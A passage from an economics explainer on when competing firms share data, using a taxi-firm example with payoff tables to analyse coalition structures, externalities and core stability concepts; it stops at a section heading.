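When there is no dominant rival, the second retailer refuses to share all of its data, because data about the 26 customers it already serves would only let the first retailer take half of them. Data about the 5 customers creates new sales, so both retailers are happy to share it.

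When two small retailers face a dominant rival, both benefit from sharing all their data. If only one of them makes a customer the right offer, it has a one-in-two chance of the sale. If both do, they have a two-in-three chance between them, and the extra sales come from the dominant firm. Each retailer loses some customers to the other and gains some in return, but together they sell more.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz then find the best scheme for any number of products, provided that the two firms' combined data is enough to identify what every customer wants. If neither firm would earn more alone than under full sharing, they share everything. Otherwise the stronger firm receives all the data, while the weaker one gets the right answer only some of the time and otherwise relies on its own guess. With a dominant rival, every optimal scheme reveals everything either to both firms or to just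 one, which ends up exactly as well off as it was before sharing. Tsoy and Konstantinov's model likewise has the firm in the better position receive all the data while sharing only part of its own.

Under the same condition, if sharing helps the small firms when they face no dominant rival, it also helps them when they face one. But this can fail when even the combined data leaves some doubt about what customers want. Suppose the firms' records show that a group of customers has a 70 per cent chance of wanting X and a 30 per cent chance of wanting Y. Against a dominant rival, the two firms would together make 50 sales per 100 customers if one offered X and the other Y, but 47 if both offered X. Each firm nevertheless does better by offering X, whatever the other does. Shared data can therefore lead both firms to compete for the same sale, and in some markets the small firms gain from sharing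 only when there is no dominant rival.

### When firms don't know what the data is worth

Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, and Tsoy and Konstantinov assumed that firms know how much data their rivals hold, but real firms often know much less about each other.

The basic difficulty, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that a buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. If A shows C its trip records so that C can value them, C gets the records without paying.

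Private valuations are a further obstacle. Suppose only C knows how much A's data would help it, only A knows how much sharing would hurt, and neither can be sure that C's benefit exceeds A's loss. Each firm then has a reason to misstate its figure to get a better price. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, unless an outsider puts in money, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever C's benefit exceeds A's loss. In the standard example, the benefit and the loss are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, the sale goes through only if the benefit exceeds the loss by at least 0.25, and the parties get on average about 84 per cent of the gains they would get with full information.

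This theorem does not apply when both firms know that a sale is worthwhile, as in the running example, where C gains 2.5 times what A loses from sharing data of any quality. But a sale can still fail if C doesn't know how good the data is. Suppose A knows the quality, while C knows only that every quality from useless to excellent is equally likely. At any given price, A sells unless it would lose more than the price by sharing. On average, A loses only half the price by sharing the data it is willing to sell, so C will buy only if it gains at least twice what A loses. Under Cournot competition with γ = 0.8 it does, and the sale goes through. Under Bertrand competition C gains only 1.7 times what A loses, so no price leads to a sale, even though a sale would benefit both firms whatever the quality.

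Firms may also hide data. A firm that sends only half its records to a pool can still use the other half itself, while its rivals' models get worse. Under the contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose, a firm that hides records receives less data back. They prove that a firm never gains by hiding records if each extra record improves predictions by less than the one before. The Expedia data didn't quite meet this condition, but a firm that hid records on its own still gained at most 0.04 per cent. When two firms hid records at once, the largest gain was 1.4 per cent. Firms can't exaggerate how much data they have, because they must supply whatever they declare. But the contract depends on the number of records and not their quality, so a taxi firm could still send records of its oldest and least useful trips.

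Trial models could get around Arrow's problem by letting C learn how useful the data is without seeing it. A neutral party could train a model on both firms' records, test it on trips that C had set aside, and tell C how much the predictions improved. Repeating the test with different amounts of data would produce the learning curve that the firms need for their negotiation. Colin-Mourre and colleagues produced such a curve for the Expedia data by training 20 models at each of 20 data sizes, from 100 to 20,000 bookings. They warn that the amount of computing required could make this impractical at scale. The results of a trial also apply only to the records A submitted, so the final agreement would have to cover those same records.

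Both firms have to trust whoever runs the trial. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, the mediator can be a data services company or a cryptographic protocol, such as one for federated learning, in which firms train a model together without exchanging raw records. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume that the firms give the mediator true data. They argue that a service provider often stores its clients' real data already, and that a firm whose partner sent false data would eventually notice that its recommendations were worse than they should be and could then leave. The threat of leaving matters only to a partner that wants the arrangement to continue.

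Exchanging data in stages limits how much a firm can lose before it notices that the other isn't sharing. If A handed over its 29 units first and C then kept its own data, A would lose about 4.4 points. If they exchanged the data in four equal instalments, A would risk only 1.4 points on the first. That is more than a quarter of the full loss, because the first records help C most. C might still be tempted to keep its last instalment, but taxi firms record new trips every day, so the exchange can continue without a final instalment.

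## What a third firm changes

When A and C are the only firms in the market, they either share data or they don't, and their deal affects only themselves and their customers. With a third firm, several different groups can form, and any two firms that pool their data make the third worse off.

A coalition structure divides all the firms into separate groups, and the firms in each group pool their data. Two firms have two structures, together or apart. Three firms have five: all separate, three ways for two firms to pool without the third, and the grand coalition, which contains every firm. Four firms have 15 structures and five have 52.

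*Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* gives a rule for counting coalition structures, which are the ways to divide firms into groups. The rule works because a newcomer can either join an existing group or stay alone. For example, three firms can form two groups in three ways. A fourth firm can join either group in each case, which makes six ways, or it can stay alone while the other three form one group, which makes seven. Four firms can also form one group (one way), three groups (six ways) or four groups (one way), for a total of 15 structures. Ten firms have 115,975 structures.

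Coalition structures describe only agreements in which every firm in a group shares data with every other firm in it, but real agreements can be looser. Liu and Chow list several looser forms in *Efficient and stable data-sharing in a public transit oligopoly*. In one, B exchanges data with both A and C, but A and C exchange nothing with each other. In another, a firm can only publish its data to everyone or keep it to itself.

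### The five outcomes compared

The Cournot formula that Tsoy and Konstantinov use works for any number of firms, so the payoff index can rank all five structures. Suppose A and B pool. Each can then use 180 units of data, while C still has 60, and A's index is

1000 × [−2.8/180 + 0.8 × (1/180 + 1/60)] = −15.6 + 17.8 = 2.2

The table gives the same calculation for every firm and structure, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1. The totals come from unrounded figures.

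| Who pools | A (100) | B (80) | C (60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −4.7 | −13.7 | −28.7 | −47.0 |
| A and B | 2.2 | 2.2 | −37.8 | −33.3 |
| A and C | −2.5 | −25.0 | −2.5 | −30.0 |
| B and C | −16.6 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −29.1 |
| All three | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |

The grand coalition has the highest total by a wide margin, because excess costs are lowest when every firm uses all the data, and a firm's excess cost hurts that firm more than it helps its two rivals combined. The three firms' combined supply is also highest under the grand coalition.

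Yet A and B each do better by pooling without C, with an index of 2.2 instead of −5.0. An index above zero means they earn more than they would if all three firms had perfect models. This happens because C's poor model helps them more than the flaws in their own models hurt them.

When A and B leave C out, they gain 14.4 points between them and C loses 32.8. C could therefore pay A and B enough to include it and still be better off, if the firms can agree on a side payment. Without payments, the pair that does best for itself is also the worst of the three pairs for the industry, because it leaves the firm with the least data without a partner.

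A does slightly worse when all three firms pool their data than when none do, because it already has the best model and pooling removes that lead. But it does far worse than in either case if B and C pool without it.

If data has a large effect on costs, a pool can drive the remaining firm out of the market. Suppose a, the unit cost with a perfect model, is 0.5. When nobody shares, C can keep selling as long as its imperfect model adds less than about 0.35 to its unit cost. Once A and B pool their data, that limit falls to about 0.26.

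### Effects on firms outside the group

An externality is an effect of one group's agreement on firms outside it. In this model, a pool lowers each outsider's index by γ times the sum of its members' cost savings. When A and B pool, A saves 4.4 points and B saves 6.9, so C loses 0.8 × 11.4, or 9.1 points. The pool of B and C causes the largest loss, 11.9 points for A, because B and C start with the least data and improve the most.

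Some agreements help outsiders. When a cartel restricts its output, for example, firms that haven't joined benefit (Eyckmans and Finus 2009). Eyckmans and Finus observe that such positive externalities tempt firms to stay outside, which keeps stable groups small, while negative externalities encourage firms to cooperate and lead to large groups. Data pools among close competitors usually have negative externalities, so C would want to join A and B, but a large group forms only if its members want to admit newcomers.

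Externalities also complicate the mathematics. Cooperative games are traditionally described with a characteristic function, which gives each possible group a single value for what its members can achieve together. That is enough if a group's value doesn't depend on what everyone else does, but here it does. A alone is worth −4.7 if B and C stay separate and −16.6 if they pool, so no single number is right.

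Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, introduced a more general description, the partition function, which gives a value to each group within each coalition structure. A alone therefore has two values, one for when B and C are together and one for when they are separate. With three firms, there are 10 values instead of 7, and with five there are 151 instead of 31. According to *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013), a game has externalities if any group's value differs between two structures that both contain it. If there are no externalities, the partition function reduces to a characteristic function.

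With a characteristic function, an analyst can find the coalition structure with the highest total value without checking every structure. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) describes exact methods that solve the problem for every subset of the players and then combine the results, in a number of steps that grows as 3ⁿ for n players. This shortcut doesn't work when there are externalities, because the best way to divide some of the firms may depend on how the others are grouped.

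A firm considering acting alone also has to guess what the others will do. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let each group assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might organise themselves, and calculate its own value as the average across those cases, weighted by those probabilities. If A thinks that B and C would pool their data with probability p, its expected index alone is about −4.7 − 11.9p. A prefers acting alone to joining the grand coalition only if p is below about 3 per cent.

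The problem would be much easier without externalities, that is, if players' rewards didn't depend on each other's actions. Liu and Chow describe a 2003 result by Slikker, Norde and Tijs about players who share information in this setting. Every member can do better as a group grows, so everyone joins the grand coalition. The taxi model gives the same result at γ = 0, where each firm's index depends only on its own data.

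### A and C pool at B's expense

A refuses to pool all its data when C is the only other firm in the market, but when B is there too, pooling with C raises A's index from −4.7 to −2.5.

The data and the cost savings are the same in both cases, but A gains more from a lower cost when B is in the market. When A's cost falls, it expands and its rivals cut back. With B there, A can win customers from two firms instead of one, and the weight on its own cost rises from 2 to 2.8. A's saving of 3.75 points is now worth 10.5 to it, more than the 8.3 it loses from C's improvement. Much of this gain comes from B, whose index falls by 11.3 points even though its own data and costs haven't changed.

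More generally, suppose there are m firms in the market and the others don't change their groups. Firm i gains from pooling with firm j if

(2 + γ(m − 2)) × i's cost saving > γ × j's cost saving

At γ = 0.8 and β = 1, a firm in a two-firm market will share data only with a partner whose dataset is at least 63 per cent the size of its own. This threshold falls to 53 per cent with three firms and 43 per cent with five. Extra competitors therefore make firms more willing to share with one another, though not necessarily with every firm in the market.

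A firm's gain from sharing data also depends on who its partner is. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) studies competitors that form associations to cut their costs, and splits a firm's gain from switching groups into an effect on its own cost and two effects on competition. If A drops C as a partner and pools data with B instead, A's index rises by 4.7 points. Access to more data accounts for only 1.9 of these. A gains another 8.3 because C loses access to A's data, and loses 5.6 because B's model gets better. A's preference for B over C therefore depends more on which rival it strengthens than on whose data is more useful.

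Some evidence suggests that real firms think this way. Belleflamme cites work by Axelrod and colleagues on nine computer companies that each joined one of two alliances in 1988, backing rival standards for the Unix operating system. The researchers assumed that firms want to be in a large alliance without close rivals, and their model gave a robust estimate of which companies joined which alliance. The companies faced a similar trade-off, although their alliances were about standards rather than data.

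### When two firms gain by excluding the third

Two firms may exclude a third even if all three are the same size, so A and B do not necessarily exclude C because it has less data to offer.

Give each firm one unit of data, with β = 1, and leave out the factor of 1000. If two firms pool, each has an index of

−(2 + γ)/2 + γ × (1/2 + 1) = γ − 1

If all three pool, each has

−(2 + γ)/3 + γ × (1/3 + 1/3) = (γ − 2)/3

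The two firms prefer to exclude the third if γ − 1 > (γ − 2)/3, which simplifies to γ > 1/2. Excluding the third firm keeps its model poor, but it also deprives the other two of data that would improve their own models. When γ is below 1/2, that data is worth more to them than the advantage of having a weak rival.

Harder learning tasks make exclusion less attractive, because the third firm's data is still useful to two firms that have pooled theirs. The threshold rises to 0.61 when β is 1/2 and approaches 0.74 as β approaches zero. It falls to about 0.43 under Bertrand competition with β = 1.

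When the firms differ in size, a pool of all but one of them behaves like a single large firm deciding whether to share data with a smaller one. Admitting the last firm lowers each member's own cost, but it also lowers the costs of the member's partners, who are also its rivals. These effects partly cancel, leaving a net weight of 2 on the pool's cost saving against γ on the newcomer's, which is the same condition as for two firms with a market to themselves. At γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the pool admits the last firm only if that firm has at least 63 per cent as much data as the whole pool.

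A and B would leave C out, because C has only 33 per cent as much data as they have combined. A and C would also leave B out, because B has only 50 per cent as much as they have combined. But B and C would welcome A, which has 71 per cent as much as they have combined.

The same rule suggests that complete pooling is hard to achieve in markets with many firms. With m equal firms and β = 1, the others prefer to exclude the last firm when γ exceeds 2/(m − 1)², which is 0.22 for four firms and 0.125 for five. An additional firm adds proportionally less to a larger pool but still competes with its members. With ten equal firms, nine would rather exclude the tenth even if customers hardly ever switched between firms.

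These calculations show what the firms would prefer, not what they will do. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, models how firms form cost-cutting associations as a game and finds that the associations that result are asymmetric and inefficient. Belleflamme notes that the firms in that model start out identical, so the asymmetry doesn't come from differences between them.

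### Sharing data about demand in public transit

Data lowers costs in the taxi model, but in the market Liu and Chow study, it helps firms estimate demand. They simulate three transit operators that run fixed routes and have to decide how often to run their vehicles without knowing how many people want to travel. Each operator sees roughly how many passengers use its own services. Operators that share data also see each other's passenger counts, so they can estimate demand better, but each still sets its own frequencies to maximise its own profit. Liu and Chow compute an equilibrium for each coalition structure, which gives them a partition function.

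In their first example, three identical operators compete on a single route. Demand is either 3,000 or 6,000 passengers, with equal probability, and people can also choose not to travel. When nobody shares data, each operator has an expected profit of 571. If two share, they get 593 each and the third gets 404. If all three share, each gets 524. As in the taxi example, two firms gain by excluding the third, but here total profit is highest when nobody shares.

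Liu and Chow's explanation is that fully informed operators compete too hard when demand is high and neglect passengers when it is low. The frequencies they report support the second claim better than the first. With full sharing, each operator runs a vehicle about every 10 minutes when demand is high, no more often than without sharing. When demand is low, it runs one only every 17 minutes, and some people stop using the service.

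They calculate that a subsidy of 18 would be enough to bring about the grand coalition, because total profit is 18 lower when all three operators share than when only two do. However, the two already sharing would lose 138 between them, so this subsidy is enough only if the third operator gives them its entire gain of 120.

In the second, more surprising example, the operators run complementary services, so some passengers need more than one of them to complete a trip. More passengers for one operator often means more for the others, so one might expect all three to benefit from sharing data.

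| Who shares | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,155 | 1,792 | 1,155 | 4,102 |
| 1 and 2 | 2,803 | 3,878 | 804 | 7,485 |
| 1 and 3 | 5,322 | 1,057 | 5,324 | 11,703 |
| 2 and 3 | 629 | 5,937 | 3,461 | 10,027 |
| All three | 1,136 | 1,827 | 1,136 | 4,099 |

Any two operators gain a lot by sharing, but when all three share, they earn almost exactly what they would with no sharing. Liu and Chow conclude that complementary services don't guarantee a grand coalition. Their explanation is that two operators who share can concentrate on the times when demand is high and cut services when it is low, so the operator they left out loses passengers.

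The exact numbers may not be reliable. Operators 1 and 3 earn the same when nobody shares and when everyone does, so they appear to be in equivalent positions. Operator 2 should then do equally well by sharing with either of them, but it earns 3,878 with one and 5,937 with the other. Liu and Chow acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium, so it may have found different kinds of equilibrium in the two cases. They also say that complementary operators form a grand coalition under some other settings. The example therefore shows that complementary firms won't always share, but it isn't evidence of how often they won't.

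When Liu and Chow varied the ratio of operating costs to fares, they found more sharing when the ratio was low or high, and less when it was in between. Their main example was in the middle range, so it doesn't show that competing operators always split up.

A final simulation covers a larger network in which three operators run two lines each and mostly compete. Operators 1 and 3, the weaker two, both gain by sharing without operator 2. Operator 2 also gains, by about 3 per cent, even though it is left out. That gain could be noise in the simulation, but the outsider gains much more when operators 1 and 2 share. Operator 3's profit then rises by 75 per cent, from 90 to 157, while operators 1 and 2 both lose money by sharing. An agreement to share data can therefore help a competitor that isn't part of it, at least when the data is about demand and doesn't directly lower anyone's costs.

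## Which coalitions are stable

A and B would like to leave C out, and C would pay a lot to be let in. An arrangement among the three can last only if no group of firms could do better by dropping it. A group that could do better is called a blocking coalition, and the core is the set of outcomes that no group can block. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) traces the idea to a 1953 thesis by Donald Gillies and to later work by Lloyd Shapley.

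### The core for two firms

With two firms, a deal is in the core if each firm gets at least what it would earn alone and no joint gain goes unused. Suppose A and C are the only firms in the market and can make side payments. Pooling lowers A's index by 0.8 points and raises C's by 17.8. The core then consists of full pooling with any payment from C to A worth between 0.8 and 17.8 points. Partial sharing is outside the core because the two firms could share more and divide the extra gain.

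The core is the set of deals that neither firm alone, nor both together, would reject. If the firms can't pay each other, it contains the deals in which C gives all its data and A gives between 6 and 77 per cent of its own. The Nash bargaining solution is a single deal within this range.

Two firms can always find a stable outcome. If pooling raises their joint profit, some payment between them makes both better off, and if it doesn't, they stay apart. Ray and Vohra (2013) note in their survey *Coalition Formation* that two parties who can sign binding agreements don't leave joint gains unused, even when each one's actions affect the other, but that three parties may.

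### Three firms that can pay each other

If all three firms pool their data and divide the total of −15.0 points among themselves with side payments, the division is in the core only if each pair gets at least what it could earn by pooling without the third firm. Those minimums, from the earlier table, are 4.4 for A and B, −5.0 for A and C, and −12.6 for B and C.

Adding up these three requirements counts every firm's share twice on the left side, because each firm belongs to two pairs. The left side comes to −30 and the right side to −13.1, so no division can meet all three requirements and the core is empty.

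This is a case of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s. The theorem can be explained with a timetable in which each firm divides its year among several groups, and a group that meets for a third of the year produces a third of its value. The core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable produces more than all the firms would by staying together all year. With three firms, the timetable to check has each firm spending half the year with each of the other two, so the core is empty if half the sum of the pairs' values exceeds the value of all three. Here half the sum is −6.6 and the value of all three is −15.0, so the core is empty.

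Dehez and Pacini write the three-player stability condition as five inequalities. Four of them compare the grand coalition with the ways of dividing the firms into separate groups. The taxi firms satisfy all four, so full pooling is worth more than any division. If a firm on its own is worth what it earns when nobody shares, the best division pairs B with C and leaves A alone, and is worth −17.2. Full pooling is still unstable because the firms fail the fifth inequality.

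Each pair of firms is worth so much because its value includes the advantage of facing a badly informed rival. The three pairs can't all have that advantage at once, but each can threaten to take it.

Games with an empty core are fairly unusual. Dehez and Pacini consider three-player games in which combining groups never reduces their total value. By their figures, five in six of these games have a non-empty core if every set of pair values is equally likely. Real markets aren't random draws, though, and close competitors with similar amounts of data seem especially likely to be in a game with an empty core.

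The result depends mostly on product similarity. With the same three datasets and β = 1, the core is non-empty when γ is below about 0.48. At γ = 0.4, for example, C could pay A 5.7 points and B 0.2, and no pair could then do better by leaving out the third firm. On a harder task, with β = 1/2, the limit rises to about 0.60, which is still below the 0.8 in the running example.

### A bargain that keeps coming apart

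An empty core is easier to picture as a series of offers. At first, A and B pool without C, and each has 2.2 points while C has −37.8. C then proposes that all three pool, and offers to transfer 7.2 points each to A and B so that they do no worse than before. C ends up with −19.4, a large improvement.

But A and C now have only −17.2 together, and they could have −5.0 by dropping B. They do so and split the gain equally. B falls to −25.0, so B makes C a better offer, and then A makes B a better offer still. The table shows one possible sequence, including side payments.

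| Who pools | A | B | C | Who prefers this to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with C paying A and B | 2.2 | 2.2 | −19.4 | |
| A and C | 8.3 | −25.0 | −13.3 | A and C |
| B and C | −16.6 | −0.6 | −12.0 | B and C |
| A and B | 4.0 | 0.4 | −37.8 | A and B |

After the last row, C can again offer A and B as much as they are already getting if they let it join, and the sequence can start over. No firm makes a mistake at any step, at least if firms consider only the next deal. A different first offer from C wouldn't make the agreement stable, because under any division some pair gets less than it could earn by itself.

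### Stable groups without side payments

Competitors may be unable to pay each other, perhaps because a large payment between rivals would attract a competition authority's attention. If they must also pool either all their data or none, each firm's profit depends only on which coalitions form, and there are five outcomes to check.

For this case, Tsoy and Konstantinov use a version of the α-core, which is the set of coalition structures that no group of firms blocks. A group blocks a structure if every member would earn strictly more by forming the new group, however the remaining firms then arrange themselves.

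In the running example, A and B each get 2.2 when they pool without C. A's next best result is −2.5, in the pool with C, and B's is −5.0, in the grand coalition. A and B therefore block all four of the other structures. Since C is the only firm outside their group, they don't have to guess how outsiders will regroup. No group blocks their pool, because A and B do worse in every other structure and C can't form a new group without one of them. The α-core therefore contains only the structure in which A and B pool and C stays alone.

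Side payments therefore have a mixed effect. At γ = 0.8, the only stable outcome without payments has a total of −33.3. With payments, every firm would accept full pooling over that outcome, but any excluded firm could also bid for a partner, so no outcome is stable. Payments do much better when γ is between about 0.22 and 0.48. Without them, A and B would exclude C, but with them C can pay to join a stable grand coalition.

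### A structure that is always in the α-core

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the α-core in their model is never empty, for any number of firms. Their proof identifies one structure that always belongs to it:

- Rank the firms from most data to least.
- Consider the splits in which the largest firm, the two largest, the three largest and so on form one pool and all the remaining firms form another. The last of these is the grand coalition.
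- Choose the split that gives the largest firm the highest profit.

In the running example, A gets −16.6 if it faces a pool of B and C, 2.2 if it pools with B, and −5.0 if all three pool. The theorem therefore selects the pool of A and B.

The proof uses the fact that members of the same pool have the same costs and so earn the same profit. A group of k firms doesn't block if it would fail to gain by leaving when all the other firms respond by pooling together.

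The first case is a group that includes a firm from the top pool. If the group has k members, they can't hold more data than the k largest firms, so each earns at most what the largest firm would earn in a pool of the k largest. The chosen split already gives every firm in the top pool the highest profit the largest firm can get from any of these splits, so the member from the top pool gains nothing by leaving.

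A group made up only of firms from the bottom pool also gains nothing by leaving. Its members lose access to some data, so their costs rise or stay the same. The partners they leave behind join the top pool, which holds at least as much data as the bottom pool did, so those partners become no weaker as rivals.

The top pool must hold at least as much data as the bottom one because otherwise the largest firm would earn more by pooling with everybody, and the rule would have chosen the grand coalition. (The published proof leaves out this step, but needs it. A bottom pool with more data than the top one could gain by expelling a tiny member that was getting good data and contributing almost none.)

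The theorem guarantees that a stable structure exists, but not that it is good for the industry. In the running example, the selected structure has a lower total than any other except no sharing at all. The selected structure also need not be the only stable one, and in some markets it is the less believable of two.

### When a threat is not believable

Tsoy and Konstantinov illustrate the problem with three firms of very different sizes. To put numbers on it, give them 1,000, 100 and 10 units of data, with γ = 0.8 and β = 1 as before. (The index is meaningful here only if b is small enough for the smallest firm to stay in business.)

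| Who pools | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85.2 | 52.8 | −271.2 |
| The two largest | 78.2 | 78.2 | −278.5 |
| The two smallest | 11.7 | −17.4 | −17.4 |

Two structures are in the α-core: no sharing, and a pool of the two largest firms. The pool is implausible, because the largest firm's index would rise from 78.2 to 85.2 if it left and the other two firms stayed apart. It counts as stable only because the middle and smallest firms might pool, which would cut the largest firm's index to 11.7. But the middle firm would never agree to that, because its index would fall from 52.8 alone to −17.4 with the smallest firm, which would gain enormously from the middle firm's data and offer almost nothing back.

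The α-core keeps such structures because a group must gain under every possible response by outsiders, including responses that would hurt the outsiders themselves. In the traditional version, as Chander (2010) describes it in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, the group chooses its strategy first and the outsiders then choose whatever minimises the group's payoff. Under this version, C could threaten to flood the city with cheap taxis and ruin itself along with A and B. Tsoy and Konstantinov's version is milder because outsiders can only change whom they share data with and otherwise compete as usual.

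Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, call the outsiders in the traditional version "bloodthirsty". They point out that when two Cournot competitors negotiate, each can drive the other's profit to zero, so the α-core includes every efficient agreement that gives each firm at least zero profit. A firm is unlikely to accept less than its profit under ordinary competition, because it can get that profit by walking out.

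### If outsiders split up

A different assumption is that the firms outside a departing group act separately, each doing what is best for itself. This gives the γ-core (the name has nothing to do with product similarity). Chander and Tulkens (1997) developed it in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* for countries negotiating over cross-border pollution. They saw no reason why countries outside an agreement should pollute as much as possible just to punish its members. They proved that the γ-core of their pollution game is non-empty by constructing an agreement in it, which combines payments between countries with a joint plan for cutting emissions.

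The γ assumption gives the sensible result for the three very unequal firms. The largest firm expects 85.2 if it leaves the pool, so it leaves, and only the structure with no sharing is stable.

Taken literally, the assumption implies that when A and B pool their data without C, C could "leave" by itself and expect A and B to split up, although C was never in their group. Ray and Vohra describe a version by Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz that avoids this because only the group that loses members breaks up, and the other groups stay as they are.

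Assuming that outsiders stay separate also makes leaving the grand coalition look less attractive for pollution but more attractive for data. Chander and Tulkens note that a group of countries is generally better off if the outsiders form groups of their own, because those groups cut pollution for everyone. Among data-sharing competitors, outsiders who pool their data become stronger rivals. If A left the grand coalition, it would get −4.7 if B and C separated, but −16.6 if they stayed together.

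Some authors make the opposite assumption, that everyone outside the departing group stays together as a single group. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept* (2024) calls this the δ version. The choice of assumption can determine whether the core is empty. Chander discusses an example by Eric Maskin in which three players can produce a public good worth 24 if they all cooperate. The three pairs can produce 12, 13 and 14, and a player who stands aside while the other two cooperate gets 9 without contributing. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets zero. When a player who leaves expects the others to split up, the three players need a total of at least 19.5, half the sum of the pairs' values, to keep every pair from leaving. This is below 24, and the core is non-empty. When that player expects the others to stay together, each player demands at least 9. The total of 27 exceeds the 24 available, so the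 core is empty.

Chander defends the γ assumption with a model of repeated negotiation. In each round, every player announces whether it will cooperate. Those who say yes form a group and then decide whether to keep or dissolve it. If everybody ends up alone, they play another round, and the delay does not reduce their payoffs. Suppose two players say yes and the third holds out. If the γ-core is non-empty and the players divide their gains in line with it, the two expect more from eventual full cooperation than from their own partnership. They therefore dissolve it, so the third player cannot free-ride, and all three end up cooperating.

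This defence doesn't work for the taxi firms. In the running example, the γ-core with side payments is empty because, for any division, some pair would do better on its own. Each pair leaves only one firm outside, so there is no outside pool to break up. B and C also have no reason to dissolve their pool if A leaves, because pooling raises B's index from −13.7 to −6.3 and C's from −28.7 to −6.3.

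Chander also applies the γ-core to Cournot competitors and finds that it is never empty. This differs from the result for the taxi firms because Chander's groups are cartels that set output together, while the taxi firms share data and go on competing. Suppose three identical firms with no costs face a price of 1 minus their total output. Competing separately, each earns 1/16. Two of them in a cartel earn 1/9 between them, which is less than the 1/8 they would earn separately, because the third firm expands when they cut back. All three together earn 1/4, which is more than half the sum of the pairs' values, 1/6, so the condition holds. A pair gains little by leaving the three-firm cartel because its lower output helps the third firm. It would gain a lot by leaving a data pool, since its better model would hurt the firm left out.

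### If firms look ahead

No fixed assumption about outsiders works in every market. If A left the grand coalition, B and C would pool, so the pessimistic assumption is right. If the firm with 1,000 units left its partner, the other two would stay apart, so the γ assumption is right. A better approach is to work out what the outsiders would want to do. In *The Core in Normal Form Games*, Kóczy requires the outsiders' reaction to be a solution of the smaller game left to them. That game may have more than one solution, and a group can expect the best or the worst of them, so Kóczy gets two versions of the core.

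Ray and Vohra require a departing group to consider whether it will itself break up, and whether the firms it leaves behind will. In their model, all the players start together in the grand coalition. A group can leave and later split again, but groups that have separated never rejoin. The analysis starts from the structure in which every player is alone, which can't break up any further, and works back towards the grand coalition. At each stage, a group can threaten to leave only if the resulting arrangement would itself last.

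In the running example without side payments, all three pairs are stable because both members would lose by splitting up. The grand coalition is unstable because A and B would gain by leaving it together. A and C would also gain by leaving together, getting −2.5 each instead of −5.0, but B and C would not.

Ray and Vohra's approach also rules out the grand coalition, but it leaves two pairs that could plausibly replace it, while the α-core leaves one. If A and C leave first, B can't form a new pool with A, although both would gain from it, because the approach doesn't allow new mergers. Ray and Vohra present this rule as a limitation and say it is far from trivial to remove.

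The same rule affects the prediction for the very unequal firms. Ray and Vohra's approach correctly predicts that the largest firm will leave its partner, but partly for the wrong reason. It rules out the threat of a merger between the other two firms because the rule forbids one, when the actual reason is that the middle firm wouldn't want to merge. If the middle firm did want to, the prediction would be wrong.

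Ray and Vohra show that with three or more players, every lasting agreement can be inefficient, even if everyone is fully informed and contracts are binding. This contradicts a common view among economists, associated with Ronald Coase, that people who can bargain freely will capture all the gains from cooperation. In Ray and Vohra's calculations for identical Cournot firms forming cartels, an efficient agreement exists with up to four firms and with nine, but the outcome must be inefficient with five to eight. The grand coalition, which includes every firm, is stable when the smaller arrangements that could replace it are themselves unstable, and that depends on the exact number of firms.

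Ray and Vohra's later survey (2013) drops the ban on new mergers. In its framework, groups move one after another and can invite partners, and everyone judges a move by the whole stream of profits that will follow. A firm can then accept a loss today for a better position later, or turn down a gain it expects to be short-lived. This is more realistic, but the analyst has to specify who can move when and whether signed agreements can be reopened.

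### What an empty core predicts

At least two firms pool their data at every step in the sequence of offers above, so an empty core doesn't imply that the three firms won't share data. Sharing nothing is among the least stable outcomes, because any two firms would gain by pooling.

When the core is empty, an agreement that firms can leave freely is likely to be unstable, because two of the firms have a better deal available whatever the terms. We might therefore expect partners to change often, or firms to try to bind each other with exclusivity clauses, long contracts and penalties for leaving. If the first two firms to sign can't back out, their pool may last simply because they signed first, but we can't use the core to predict which two those will be.

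Ray and Vohra conclude that inefficient outcomes are common even when agreements bind forever. Letting the parties renegotiate can restore efficiency if groups don't affect outsiders, but not in general. The taxi firms' pools do affect outsiders, so renegotiation may not make their outcome efficient.

A subsidy equal to the shortfall of 8.4 points, paid only if all three firms pool their data, would be just enough to make the core non-empty. The only stable division would then give A 6.0, B −1.6 and C −11.0. C would have to add 6.0 points to the subsidy, and most of the combined amount would go to A, the firm that needs the others' data least. Alternatively, a regulator could forbid two firms to pool without the third. Full pooling, with a total of −15.0, would then only have to beat no sharing, with a total of −47.0, and many divisions would be stable.

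A and C's threat to leave B is strongest before the first exchange of data. The calculation of what A and C would earn without B assumes that B loses their records when they leave, but B would keep its copies of anything already shared. After the first exchange, the threat's strength depends on how quickly old trip records lose value.

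## When each firm chooses its partners and how much to give them

Firms don't have to form pools. They can also make a separate deal with each partner and give one partner more than another.

A table of fractions covers both cases. Let x_ij be the share of firm j's data that firm i receives. Firm i can then use

N_i = n_i + sum over the other firms of x_ij × n_j

units of data, where n_i is the amount it holds itself. The payoff index follows from these totals as before.

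Suppose each pair of taxi firms swaps data one for one, until the smaller firm has no more to give. A and B swap 80 units, and C swaps 60 units with each of them.

| Receiver | From A (100) | From B (80) | From C (60) | Data it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | 100% | 240 |
| B | 80% | – | 100% | 220 |
| C | 60% | 75% | – | 180 |

A pool is a special case, with 100 per cent between any two members and zero between members and outsiders.

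### Which links last

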